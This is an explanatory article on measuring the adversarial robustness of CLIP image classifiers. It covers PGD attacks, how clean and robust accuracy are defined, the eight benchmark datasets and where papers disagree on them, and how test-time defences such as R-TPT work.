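# Measuring adversarial robustness and clean accuracy together on fine-grained image classification datasets

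## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and how an attack is run

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers who measure it also report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right, because the two can differ widely. In *AGC*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, an image classifier that OpenAI released in 2021, on eight public image collections whose subjects range from pet breeds and aircraft models to textures and satellite photographs. Its accuracy averaged 61.4% on the unaltered images, but fell to 0.0% on every collection after an attack that changed no pixel value by more than 4/255 of the full brightness range.

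Larger and better-trained versions do no better under attack, so high clean accuracy does not predict high robust accuracy. In the same experiments, the larger ViT-L/14 averaged 69.1% before the attack and 0.0% after it. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked a ViT-L/14 trained on a different dataset, DataComp-1B, and its average on the same eight datasets fell from 76.1% to 0.01%.

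### How CLIP turns an image into a label

CLIP consists of an image encoder, or backbone, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called its embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for a piece of text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training moved each picture's embedding closer in direction to its own caption's embedding and further from those of the other captions in the batch. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings align, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

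To classify an image, someone writes one caption per class, usually "a photo of a" followed by the class name. CLIP embeds the captions and the image, then predicts the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity with the image. "Zero-shot" here means that the method uses no labelled images from the dataset. The wording of the captions matters somewhat. On the pets collection, Radford and colleagues had good results from adding "a type of pet", since "boxer" alone could also mean an athlete.

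A softmax turns the cosines into probabilities. Write s(k) for the cosine between the image and the caption of class k. Then

p(k) = exp(100 · s(k)) / Σⱼ exp(100 · s(j))

The model learned the factor of 100 in training. Radford and colleagues capped it at that value because higher values made training unstable.

The public code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* has a small example with three captions and a picture that is in fact a diagram. It prints only the probabilities, but the formula runs backwards easily enough to recover how far apart the cosines were:

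| Caption | Cosine, relative to the best | exp(100 × that) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a diagram | 0 | 1 | 0.9928 |
| a dog | −0.0546 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| a cat | −0.0580 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |

So a confidence of 99% corresponds to a lead in cosine of about 0.055, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a change to the picture lowers its cosine with "a diagram" by 0.03 and raises the one with "a dog" by 0.03, the answer becomes "a dog".

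### The budget and the two accuracies

At the input size that Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, give for CLIP, 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, an image is a list of 150,528 values between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, with one number for each of those values. The perturbation budget ε caps the largest of them:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The ℓ∞ norm on the left does not depend on how many values change, so the attacker may change all 150,528 at once. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and on that scale a budget of 4/255 allows each value to move up or down by up to four levels.

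*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that lies within distance ε of a natural image and that the system misclassifies. The definition assumes that such small changes don't alter the true class, which is easy to accept when ε is four levels but harder to accept as ε grows. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit matches real threats poorly. They defend it because it is well defined, and because a system that fails under it will, they argue, almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

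Now let c(x, y) be 1 if the system gives image x its true label y, and 0 if it does not. Over n test images, clean accuracy and worst-case robust accuracy are

Acc = (1/n) Σᵢ c(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Rob(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ min c(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), with the minimum over every δ for which ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the system classifies it correctly under every permitted perturbation. An image that the system misclassifies before any perturbation counts as zero in both clean and robust accuracy.

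Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, also define robust accuracy, but use distance. For each image, they consider the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, which is zero if the system already misclassifies the image. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images for which this size exceeds ε. Plotted against ε, robust accuracy starts at clean accuracy and never rises.

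### Projected gradient descent

Nobody computes that minimum by trying every option. With whole levels and a budget of 4/255, each value has up to nine settings, and the number of possible perturbations of a single image runs to more than 143,000 digits. Attackers search instead, and most papers on CLIP use projected gradient descent (PGD), the method that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work. From a current version x(t) of the image, one step gives

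x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) )

**The loss.** An answer is either right or wrong, so correctness gives the search no gradient to follow. PGD therefore uses a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss L = −log p(y), where y is the true label. In the diagram above, the loss starts at 0.007 and reaches about 0.69 when "a dog" becomes as probable as the true label.

**The gradient.** ∇L lists, for each of the 150,528 values, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. It comes from running the calculation backwards through the image encoder, with the captions held fixed. For CLIP's softmax it works out to

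∇L = 100 · Σⱼ p(j) · (∇s(j) − ∇s(y))

Each step pushes the image away from the correct caption and towards the wrong ones, most strongly towards the wrong caption that is currently most probable. The attacker needs the true label at every step.

PGD discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its sign. This is the best use of a small step under an ℓ∞ budget. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, it would rise most when every value moved by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss, and the rise would equal the allowance times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. That sum has 150,528 terms, so individually negligible changes can add up to a large one, which partly explains how four levels can be enough.

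The loss is nonlinear, so its gradient is accurate only near the current input. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step as large as the perturbation limit allows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a smaller step, of size α, then recomputes the gradient and steps again. PGD-100 takes 100 such steps.

After each step, the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range, and also keeps it between 0 and 1. For example, a pixel value might start at level 120, with a budget of four levels and a step of one. If its gradient stays positive, the value rises to 124 in four steps and stays there, because the projection undoes every further increase. If the gradient later turns negative, the value comes back down.

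The search may start from the original image or from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can repeat it from many such points and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would find much better perturbations than PGD. This is decent evidence for ordinary networks of that kind, but weaker evidence for systems that add other components around the network. Carlini and colleagues warn that the best attack on one model may do much worse on another. They also suggest a simple way to check whether a search has run long enough, which is to double the number of steps and see whether more images are misclassified.

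### What follows from the definitions

Worst-case robust accuracy obeys two rules, whatever the system.

Robust accuracy cannot exceed the clean accuracy of the same system. Leaving the image unchanged (δ = 0) is one of the permitted perturbations, so for every image the minimum over perturbations is at most c(x, y), and the average of the minima is at most the average of the c(x, y). *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) invokes this rule when it calls clean accuracy "the upper bound of defense". A defence may well change clean accuracy, so the upper bound for a defended system is its own clean accuracy, not that of plain CLIP. If a defence makes random choices, the same argument holds with c as the probability of a correct answer, although two finite test runs can still differ slightly by chance.

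Robust accuracy also cannot rise as ε grows. Every perturbation within 1/255 is also within 4/255, so the worst case at 4/255 is at least as bad as the worst case at 1/255. Carlini and colleagues point out that at ε = 1/2 an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier must then give every image the same label, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of images in the most common class.

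Both rules hold for the worst case, and an experiment never measures the worst case directly. It measures Rob(ε; A), the share of images still correct after some particular attack A. For each image A delivers one perturbation out of the permitted set, and that one may not be the most harmful, so

Rob(ε) ≤ Rob(ε; A)

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because an attack that fails on an image may have missed a perturbation within the budget that would break it. When an attack succeeds, the perturbation it found proves that the image can be broken. Scionis and colleagues note that a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that results from a fixed set of attacks can't distinguish the two. Running several attacks and counting an image as correct only if it survives them all lowers the bound. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, works this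 way. Mathematical proofs can supply a lower bound, but according to Carlini and colleagues, they often need a network built for the purpose, and the robustness they certify is small.

This makes low scores far more informative than high ones. The 0.0% for plain CLIP is about as conclusive as a measurement can be, because the true value cannot be below zero and, given the attack's result, is not noticeably above it. If a defended system scores 40% under PGD, its worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

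The two rules can be used to check published numbers. If accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy by more than chance would explain, a stronger attack was available, since leaving the images unchanged would have caused more errors. Li and colleagues report some scores like this for defended versions of CLIP. If accuracy under attack rises as the budget increases, the attack is probably flawed, according to the list of sanity tests by Carlini and colleagues. Passing both checks proves little, because a weak attack can also pass them.

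### Changing the model or treating each input

Adversarial fine-tuning changes the model before anyone uses it. Normal training adjusts the weights θ to make the average loss small, while adversarial fine-tuning adjusts them to make the average loss small after an attack. Mądry and colleagues write this as minimising over θ the expected value of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over permitted δ. In practice, each round of training attacks a batch of images and then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the attacked copies right. *FPT-Noise* (2025) describes a typical light recipe for CLIP, which uses two PGD steps at 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Fu and Zhang explain that TeCoA, the first of these methods for CLIP, trains the model to match attacked images to the correct captions, whereas FARE uses no labels and keeps the embedding of an attacked image close to the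 one that the original CLIP gave the clean image. Adversarial fine-tuning improves robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Sheng and colleagues tested a TeCoA-trained ViT-B/32 at 4/255 on the eight datasets and found about 13% robust accuracy and 33.4% clean accuracy. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the plain ViT-B/32 had 0.0% robust accuracy and 57.4% clean accuracy.

A test-time defence runs when an image arrives, and either leaves the trained model as it is or adjusts it for that image only. The method of Sheng and colleagues makes dozens of randomly altered copies of the image, retunes the caption wording for that image, and averages the predictions, with less weight on copies whose embeddings are outliers. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, add their own perturbation to the image to counter the attacker's, and Li and colleagues shift the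 image's embedding. None of these methods needs labelled data, but they slow down every prediction. Li and colleagues timed the method of Sheng and colleagues at 0.27 seconds per image, compared with 0.0057 for plain CLIP. For measurement, the more important difference from fine-tuning is what the attacker can target. An attack on a fine-tuned model normally runs against the same weights that produce the score, but with a test-time defence it can target either the public model inside or the whole system around it. Xing and colleagues give their attacker the model's weights and gradients but no access to the test-time step.

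Either kind of defence has to be judged on both clean and robust accuracy. A system that answers "beagle" to every picture in the pets collection loses no accuracy under attack, because no perturbation changes its answer. Ranking systems by how little accuracy they lose would put it first, even though it is right only about 3% of the time because there are 37 breeds. Plain CLIP is the opposite case, since it is useful on clean images but not under attack.

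How to weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of incoming images is under attack and all errors are equally harmful, overall accuracy is (1 − q) · Acc + q · Rob. With the figures above for ViT-B/32, the TeCoA-trained model beats plain CLIP only when q exceeds roughly two thirds. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be too much. Malik and colleagues summarise each defence by the plain average of its two scores, which is equivalent to setting q to one half.

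## The eight datasets and why their scores differ between papers

Accuracy depends on the system, the images and the list of captions. Papers on defending CLIP without retraining often report results on the same eight public datasets, all older than CLIP. Caltech101 dates from 2004, and EuroSAT, the newest, from 2019. Li and colleagues list the datasets' sizes and give plain CLIP's clean accuracy on three backbones. Sheng and colleagues add ResNet-50, an older and weaker backbone.

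| Dataset | Subject | Classes | Test images | Chance (%) | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | Objects | 100 | 2,465 | 1.0 | 85.9 | 91.4 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Pets | Cats and dogs | 37 | 3,669 | 2.7 | 83.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 93.1 |
| Cars | Car models | 196 | 8,041 | 0.5 | 55.7 | 60.1 | 65.5 | 76.8 |
| Flowers | Flower species | 102 | 2,463 | 1.0 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 67.4 | 76.2 |
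| Aircraft | Aircraft models | 100 | 3,333 | 1.0 | 15.7 | 18.1 | 23.9 | 30.0 |
| DTD | Textures | 47 | 1,692 | 2.1 | 40.4 | 43.0 | 44.4 | 52.4 |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 10 | 8,100 | 10.0 | 23.7 | 35.8 | 42.2 | 55.1 |
| UCF101 | Human actions | 101 | 3,783 | 1.0 | 58.9 | 61.6 | 65.2 | 73.7 |
| Average | | | | 2.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 61.4 | 69.1 |

The low scores look different when compared with chance, the expected score of a system that picks a class at random, which is one divided by the number of classes. ResNet-50's 15.7% on Aircraft is about sixteen times chance, while its 23.7% on EuroSAT is little more than twice chance.

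### What the images show

Strictly speaking, a fine-grained dataset divides one familiar category into classes that a layperson might confuse. Four of the eight datasets fit this definition. Pets has 25 dog breeds and 12 cat breeds, Cars separates makes, models and years, and Flowers separates species. Aircraft separates variants as similar as the Boeing 737-700 and 737-800, which is probably a major reason CLIP scores low on it.

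The other four datasets are not fine-grained. Caltech101 includes categories as easy to tell apart as lobsters and grand pianos. DTD, the Describable Textures Dataset, labels surfaces with adjectives such as "striped" and "bumpy". EuroSAT consists of 64-by-64-pixel tiles from the Sentinel-2 satellites, in ten classes of land cover and land use such as forest, river and highway.

UCF101 is a collection of short videos of people doing things. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for image classifiers by taking the middle frame of each video, and later papers do the same. The test set has 3,783 images, each from a different video. Some actions are hard to recognise from a single frame, such as the run-up to a high jump, which may look much like the run-up to a long jump. A perfect score may therefore be impossible for any system given only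 that frame.

Papers in this literature often call almost any dataset other than ImageNet "fine-grained". Li and colleagues use the label for all eight datasets, as do Sheng and colleagues. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) uses it even for CIFAR10, whose ten classes include frogs and trucks. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sorts its datasets more carefully into general, fine-grained, scene and domain-specific ones, although it puts Aircraft in the last group with EuroSAT and DTD.

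### Where the suite comes from

Radford and colleagues had already tested CLIP on all eight in 2021, among 27 datasets in total. Six of the eight, all but EuroSAT and UCF101, were also among the twelve that Google researchers used in 2018 to study how well networks trained on ImageNet transfer to other images.

The list of eight comes directly from the work of Zhou and colleagues, whose method, CoOp, keeps CLIP's weights fixed and learns the opening words of the caption from a few labelled images per class. They tested it on eleven datasets: the eight, plus ImageNet, SUN397 (scenes) and Food101 (dishes). Later work reused both their list and their preparation of the data. *SuS-X* (2022) follows the same middle-frame rule for UCF101 and leaves out the same two Caltech101 classes, "BACKGROUND_Google" and "Faces_easy". Its test sets for the eight datasets are exactly the sizes given in the table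 above. *prompt learning dataset*, which zhengli97 posted on the sharing site Hugging Face, contains copies of the datasets and files whose names begin with "split_zhou", after the person who divided the images into training, validation and test sets.

In 2025, Sheng and colleagues evaluated R-TPT, a test-time defence that retunes the caption for each image, on eight of the eleven datasets. They reported ImageNet and four of its variants separately and left out SUN397 and Food101, possibly in part to save computation. Those two have 50,150 test images between them, compared with 33,546 in the eight datasets combined, and PGD-100 takes 100 gradient steps on every image.

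Li and colleagues follow this setup, and their clean scores for plain CLIP exactly match those of Sheng and colleagues on all three backbones that both papers cover. The robust scores also match, except on Aircraft, where Sheng and colleagues report a robust accuracy identical to the clean accuracy for every method they test. Plain ViT-B/16 is listed at 23.9% both before and after the attack, although it falls to 0.0% on the other seven datasets. This is almost certainly a clerical error, and it affects the averages. R-TPT's average robust accuracy on ViT-B/16 is 41.2% in the original paper. Li and colleagues give the same figures for the other seven datasets but 13.2% for Aircraft, which lowers the average to 39.9%.

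Other papers use longer lists. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts SUN397 and Food101 back, for a total of ten. Malik, Aremu and colleagues use twelve. They drop UCF101 and add Food101, Caltech256 (similar to Caltech101 but larger) and three sets of small pictures of common things, CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10. They also calibrated their defence on Caltech256, so it isn't a fully independent test. Jiang and colleagues use those twelve plus ImageNet, SUN397, Country211 (photographs to match to the country where they were taken) and PCAM (microscope images of lymph-node tissue), for a total of sixteen.

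### One name, several tests

The following table compares results for plain ViT-B/32, with no defence and no attack, from three papers. All three use the same public weights, so ideally the three numbers in each row would be identical.

| Dataset | Test images, Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues | Test images, Malik, Aremu and colleagues | Clean accuracy, Li | Clean accuracy, Liu | Clean accuracy, Malik, Aremu |
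|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 2,465 | 8,677 | 91.4 | 93.3 | 85.7 |
| Pets | 3,669 | 3,669 | 85.1 | 86.6 | 87.4 |
| Cars | 8,041 | 8,041 | 60.1 | 61.2 | 52.1 |
| Flowers | 2,463 | 6,149 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 65.4 |
| Aircraft | 3,333 | 3,333 | 18.1 | 20.6 | 20.1 |
| DTD | 1,692 | 1,880 | 43.0 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| EuroSAT | 8,100 | 27,000 | 35.8 | 50.8 | 42.6 |
| UCF101 | 3,783 | not used | 61.6 | 63.6 | not used |
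| Average of the seven shared datasets | | | 56.8 | 61.3 | 56.3 |
| Average of the paper's full list | | | 57.4 | 63.7 | 66.5 |

The last two rows show how much the choice of datasets matters. Plain CLIP's headline average is nine points higher for Malik, Aremu and colleagues than for Li and colleagues, but on the seven datasets that both use, it is half a point lower. The five extra datasets raise the overall average because they are easy for CLIP, which averages about 81% on them. Jiang and colleagues report scores within about 0.2 points of those from Malik, Aremu and colleagues on the shared seven, but their sixteen-dataset average is 61.5%.

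The test sets differ on four of the seven datasets. Zhou and colleagues' files split EuroSAT's 27,000 images into 13,500 for training, 5,400 for validation and 8,100 for testing, whereas Malik, Aremu and colleagues test on all 27,000. Testing on every image is harmless for a system that learns nothing from the dataset, but a method tuned on labelled EuroSAT images would be tested on images it was trained on. The DTD test sets differ only slightly, with 36 images per class in one and 40 in the other. On Flowers, one test set is two and a half times the size of the other, but CLIP's score changes by only 1.4 points.

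Caltech101 is the only dataset where a difference in the class list, in this case a duplicate label, probably explains most of the gap. The split files contain 8,242 images, 435 fewer than the 8,677 in the 101-class version. The difference equals the size of the "Faces_easy" class, which Zhou and colleagues discarded and the 101-class version evidently keeps. Another class, "Faces", shows the same people cropped less tightly, and CLIP has little basis for choosing between two captions that both amount to "a photo of a face". If it put every face in one of the two classes, it would get the other class entirely wrong, and a score of 91.4% would drop to about 87%. Malik, Aremu and colleagues measured 85.7%.

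The two groups report 60.1% and 52.1% on Cars, but both test sets have 8,041 images and 196 classes, so different images cannot explain the gap. On Pets and Aircraft, where the test set sizes also match, the group with the lower Cars score is ahead by about two points, so neither group's setup is simply better. The remaining explanations are the wording of the captions and class names, and perhaps small differences in how each group resized the images.

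### How much the captions explain

The largest disagreement is on EuroSAT, where plain ViT-B/32 scores 35.8% for Li and colleagues and 50.8% for Liu and colleagues. Both groups test on 8,100 images in ten classes. Li and colleagues' clean scores match those of Sheng and colleagues, who start from the generic caption "a photo of a". Liu and colleagues use "a centered satellite photo of a" followed by the class name. They combine this with class descriptions that GPT-3, a language model, wrote for an earlier project, and average the resulting text embeddings.

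The gaps are similar on the other backbones, at 13.8 points on ResNet-50 and 13.5 on ViT-B/16. Even if the two groups had drawn different sets of 8,100 images, chance would rarely account for more than a point or two, so nearly all of the gap comes from the text. The text also accounts for most of the difference between 35.8% and the 42.6% that Malik, Aremu and colleagues found on the full dataset, since accuracy on 8,100 images drawn at random from 27,000 should be within about a point of accuracy on the full set.

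It is harder to say which part of the text matters most, because Liu and colleagues' figures combine the effects of the template, the class names and GPT-3's descriptions. Class names may matter most. EuroSAT's original labels, for example, are folder names such as "AnnualCrop" and "SeaLake", and researchers have to decide how to spell them out. Separating the three effects would require running CLIP with each change on its own.

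Better captions help most where "a photo of a" describes the images badly. After EuroSAT, the largest gain is on DTD, at 6.9 points. DTD's classes are adjectives, so the generic template produces captions like "a photo of a striped", while Liu and colleagues write "striped texture". On the remaining six datasets, the gain is between 1.1 and 3.0 points. Across all eight, the new captions raise ViT-B/32's score from 57.4% to 61.6%. ViT-B/16, which needs more compute, scores about the same with the old captions (61.4%).

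Experiments with learned captions also suggest that caption wording limits CLIP's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' method, CoOp, raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 58.2% to 63.0% by learning the caption from 16 labelled images per class. The real words nearest to what CoOp learned begin "potd", "that", "filmed", "fruit", so a caption that suits CLIP need not make sense to a person. On EuroSAT, Liu and colleagues report 67.2% clean accuracy for APT, a defence that also learns caption wording from 16 labelled images per class. CLIP's image encoder must therefore separate EuroSAT's landscapes much better than a score of 35.8% suggests.

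These differences matter for robustness because papers measure a defence's loss of accuracy from the clean baseline. Liu and colleagues report average clean accuracy on the eight datasets of 61.6% for plain ViT-B/32 and 57.5% for R-TPT, an apparent loss of about four points. The paper that introduced R-TPT reports 57.4% and 57.1%, a loss of 0.3 points. R-TPT's clean scores in the two papers agree to within 0.7 points on every dataset, which suggests that Liu and colleagues ran it with its original generic caption and gave the richer text only to plain CLIP and their own method. If so, most of the apparent loss comes from the worse caption. A fair comparison would give every method the same text.

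### What each dataset does to a joint score

Clean accuracy caps worst-case robust accuracy, so the datasets that CLIP already handles well have the most influence on an average. With ViT-B/32, a defence that kept every correct answer on Caltech101 would add 11.4 points to the eight-dataset robust average. Doing the same on Aircraft would add only 2.3 points, so a defence could fail completely there with little effect on its average score.

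Losses on **Aircraft** also look small in percentage points because accuracy there starts low. Li and colleagues attacked plain ViT-B/32 at 4/255 and passed the altered images to R-TPT. R-TPT's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 76.4% on Caltech101 (14.2 points) and from 19.1% to 9.2% on Aircraft (9.9 points), so it kept 84% of its accuracy on Caltech101 but only 48% on Aircraft.

**Caltech101** has the opposite limitation. Plain CLIP scores between 91% and 95% on it with the three ViT backbones, so a defence has little room to improve clean accuracy, although a drop would still be visible. Robust accuracy differs widely between defences. Among those that Li and colleagues compared with their own, it ranged from 22.7% for the counterattack method of Xing, Zhao and Sebe to 83.8% for averaging CLIP's predictions over randomly distorted copies of the image.

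**EuroSAT** scores vary the most of the eight. Li and colleagues tested defences on ViT-B/32 that leave CLIP's weights unchanged, and clean accuracy ranged from 26.3% to 53.0%, compared with 35.8% for plain CLIP. EuroSAT also has only ten classes, so a system that always gives the same answer can score up to 11.1%, because the largest classes each hold 3,000 of the 27,000 images.

Sheng and colleagues took a ViT-B/32 trained with TeCoA on attacked images and added five different test-time methods to it, one at a time. On EuroSAT, all five had robust accuracies between 11.0% and 11.3%, and clean accuracies between 11.5% and 13.3%. Five different methods are unlikely to resist the attack equally well, so the model probably gives almost every tile the same label. Those scores still add about 1.4 points to a robust average over eight datasets, which matters because the TeCoA-trained model averages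 only 13.1% without a test-time method.

Under attack, however, accuracy can fall below chance, because the attacker steers the system towards a wrong answer. R-TPT on the ordinary ViT-B/32 scores 5.1% on EuroSAT, about half of chance.

The longer lists include a more extreme case, PCAM. It has two classes, tumour and no tumour, and plain CLIP classifies 53.0% of the clean images correctly, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing. Jiang and colleagues report the same 53.0% for their defence under attack. This is the second-highest robust score among their sixteen datasets, and it contributes 3.3 points to their 31.0% average.

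## The case for testing against an attacker who knows only the public model

Most robust scores given so far for test-time defences come from defence-unaware attacks, in which researchers compute the perturbation on plain CLIP and then pass the altered image to the defended system. Developers of test-time defences chose this kind of attack deliberately, arguing that it matches what a real attacker can do.

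### The attacker they have in mind

Few organisations can afford to train a model like CLIP, so, as Sheng and colleagues point out, most deployers pick one of a few open versions. An attacker can download the same weights and compute exact gradients. Malik, Aremu and colleagues add that this reuse concentrates the risk. Many products share one image encoder, and a perturbation that corrupts its embeddings can work against all of them.

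The defence runs on the deployer's own machines. Liu and colleagues say that CLIP's weights are public while "test-time defenses are typically deployed privately". Sheng and colleagues say that attackers "have no idea about the victim model's algorithm". Malik, Aremu and colleagues make the same assumption and list five earlier defences whose developers tested them under it.

The case for this test is strongest when the attacker targets many services at once. This attacker can't tailor an image to each service's private defence, but one image made using plain CLIP will fool every service that runs CLIP without a defence. The attack takes little compute and reduces plain CLIP's accuracy to about 0%, so a defence that stops it is useful even if a better-informed attacker could get through.

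In other respects the tests assume a well-informed attacker, who has the exact backbone, the list of classes and usually the captions too. Sheng and colleagues think a real attacker would not have the captions, but keeping them secret protects very little. They attacked DTD images using six different templates, among them "a origami" and "art of the". With every template, plain CLIP failed and their own defence, R-TPT, beat the other test-time methods.

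The case depends on whether keeping the defence secret protects more than keeping the model secret. Deployers who choose from a handful of public checkpoints may well choose from a handful of public defences too, and the code for R-TPT and its main rivals is online, so an attacker could guess which defence is in use. Xing, Zhao and Sebe acknowledge in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* that attacks designed around test-time defences have got past them on conventional classifiers.

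### The protocol and its practical merits

The procedure has five steps:

1. Load the public CLIP weights, freeze them and embed one caption per class.
2. Run PGD on this plain model for each test image, using the image's true label.
3. Save the attacked copies.
4. Run every defence on the clean images and on the saved copies.
5. Report clean and robust accuracy for each dataset, and the average over datasets.

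Sheng and colleagues take seven PGD steps at 1/255 against ResNet-50 and 100 steps at 4/255 against the ViT backbones. *SS-TPT* (Kim and Um, 2026), a later defence of the same family, keeps these settings. Liu and colleagues take ten steps against ResNet-50 and set the step size to a quarter of the budget.

The same attacked images can be used to test every defence, which saves a great deal of computing. Running PGD-100 on the 33,546 test images takes about 3.4 million gradient computations per backbone. R-TPT classifies 64 versions of each image, so an attack through the whole of R-TPT would take about 215 million, and every other defence would need its own attack. Sheng and colleagues timed R-TPT at 0.58 seconds per image on UCF101. At that speed, 100 passes over the eight datasets would take about 22 days on one graphics card, not including the extra time to compute gradients.

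The protocol also lets researchers compare defences that are hard to attack directly because they make random choices, run an optimiser during prediction, or switch on abruptly at a threshold, where the gradient carries no information. Attacking each one properly takes skill, and a poorly designed attack would make the defence look more robust than it is. With saved images, researchers can test every test-time defence against the same attack, so Malik, Aremu and colleagues can compare eight of them in a single table. Kim and Um also attack their own system end to end, approximating the steps that have no usable gradient, so direct attacks are feasible.

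Papers still differ in details that affect the scores. Malik, Aremu and colleagues attack only the images that plain CLIP classifies correctly and pass the rest to the defence unaltered. Plain CLIP gets 66.5% of their images right, so this avoids about a third of the attacks. It can also inflate robust accuracy, because an image that plain CLIP gets wrong and the defence gets right counts as a robust success even though it was never attacked.

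Comparisons with adversarially fine-tuned models are more complicated, because the attacker might use either of two public models. Sheng and colleagues give two sets of robust scores for the same TeCoA-trained ViT-B/32 at 4/255. Its robust score averages 14.0% in one table and 35.9% in the other, excluding Aircraft, where their robust scores are wrong. The clean scores are identical. The higher average almost certainly comes from images attacked using plain CLIP, and the lower one from images attacked using the TeCoA weights.

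This choice can change which method ranks higher. In the table with the higher figure, a model fine-tuned with FARE averages 44.7% robust accuracy on those seven datasets, ahead of R-TPT at 39.1%, although R-TPT has higher clean accuracy (62.5% against 46.9%). Most other papers attack a fine-tuned model's own weights. That follows from the premise if the deployer downloaded those weights too, but then only the fine-tuned model is tested against an attack designed for it.

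### R-TPT: retuning the caption and averaging over copies

R-TPT, short for robust test-time prompt tuning, modifies an earlier method called TPT, which adapts CLIP to unusual images but offers almost no protection against attacks. Both begin by making randomly altered copies of the incoming image. With the original, that gives 64 versions, or views. CLIP computes class probabilities for each view, and the method selects the views with the lowest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is:

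H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c

It is zero when all the probability sits on one class. TPT then adjusts the caption's opening words, which start as "a photo of a", to minimise the entropy of the *average* prediction over the m selected views. Sheng and colleagues call this the marginal entropy. Writing p̄ for the average prediction, they split it into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/m) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

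The identity follows from replacing the first p̄(c) in the entropy formula with the average of the pᵢ(c), and −log p̄(c) with −log pᵢ(c) + log(pᵢ(c)/p̄(c)). The first term of the sum, the pointwise entropy, is low when each view gives a confident prediction. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is low when each view's prediction is close to the average prediction.

Making the views agree is harmless when the image is clean, since the selected views already give similar answers, but it can do damage when the image has been attacked. Suppose there are two classes and two views, the attacked original and a copy whose random changes have weakened the perturbation. The original assigns 99% probability to the wrong class, and the copy assigns 80% to the right one. Their average favours the wrong class by 59.5% to 40.5%. The entropy of this average is 0.675, of which 0.278 is pointwise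 entropy and 0.397 is KL divergence. The easiest way to reduce this entropy is to shift the copy's prediction towards the wrong class.

R-TPT drops the KL term and minimises only the pointwise entropy. In the example, the attacked original has an entropy of only 0.056, which can't fall much further. Most of the possible reduction comes from the copy, whose entropy falls as CLIP assigns more probability to the right class. The method takes a single optimiser step on the four opening word vectors and does not change CLIP's weights.

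The final prediction is a weighted average over all 64 views. For each view, R-TPT computes the mean cosine similarity between its embedding and those of its K nearest neighbours among the other views:

rᵢ = (1/K) Σ cos(fᵢ, fₖ), summed over the K nearest neighbours k

A softmax over these values gives the weights. An attacked original lies far from its altered copies, and Sheng and colleagues find that its weight is close to zero. The original keeps a substantial weight when the image is clean. The softmax presumably includes a scaling factor, like the 100 in CLIP's, because cosines differ too little for a plain softmax to bring a weight close to zero.

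Sheng and colleagues switched the components on and off with ResNet-50 at a perturbation limit of 1/255. The table gives averages over the eight datasets. "Entropy tuning" without averaging is the older TPT objective.

| Averaging over views | Neighbour weights | Entropy tuning | Acc. (%) | Rob. (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 53.2 | 2.4 |
| No | No | Yes | 55.2 | 3.6 |
| Yes | No | No | 50.6 | 41.3 |
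| Yes | No | Yes | 53.3 | 44.3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 51.6 | 44.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 53.7 | 45.8 |

Plain averaging accounts for 38.9 of the 43.4 points of robust accuracy that R-TPT gains, or about 90%. The Aircraft error inflates these robust averages by about two points for plain CLIP and by less for R-TPT, but the share is still 90% without that dataset. Weighting and tuning add three points each alone and 4.5 together. They may contribute more on clean images, where plain averaging lowers accuracy by 2.6 points and weighting and tuning more than recover the loss.

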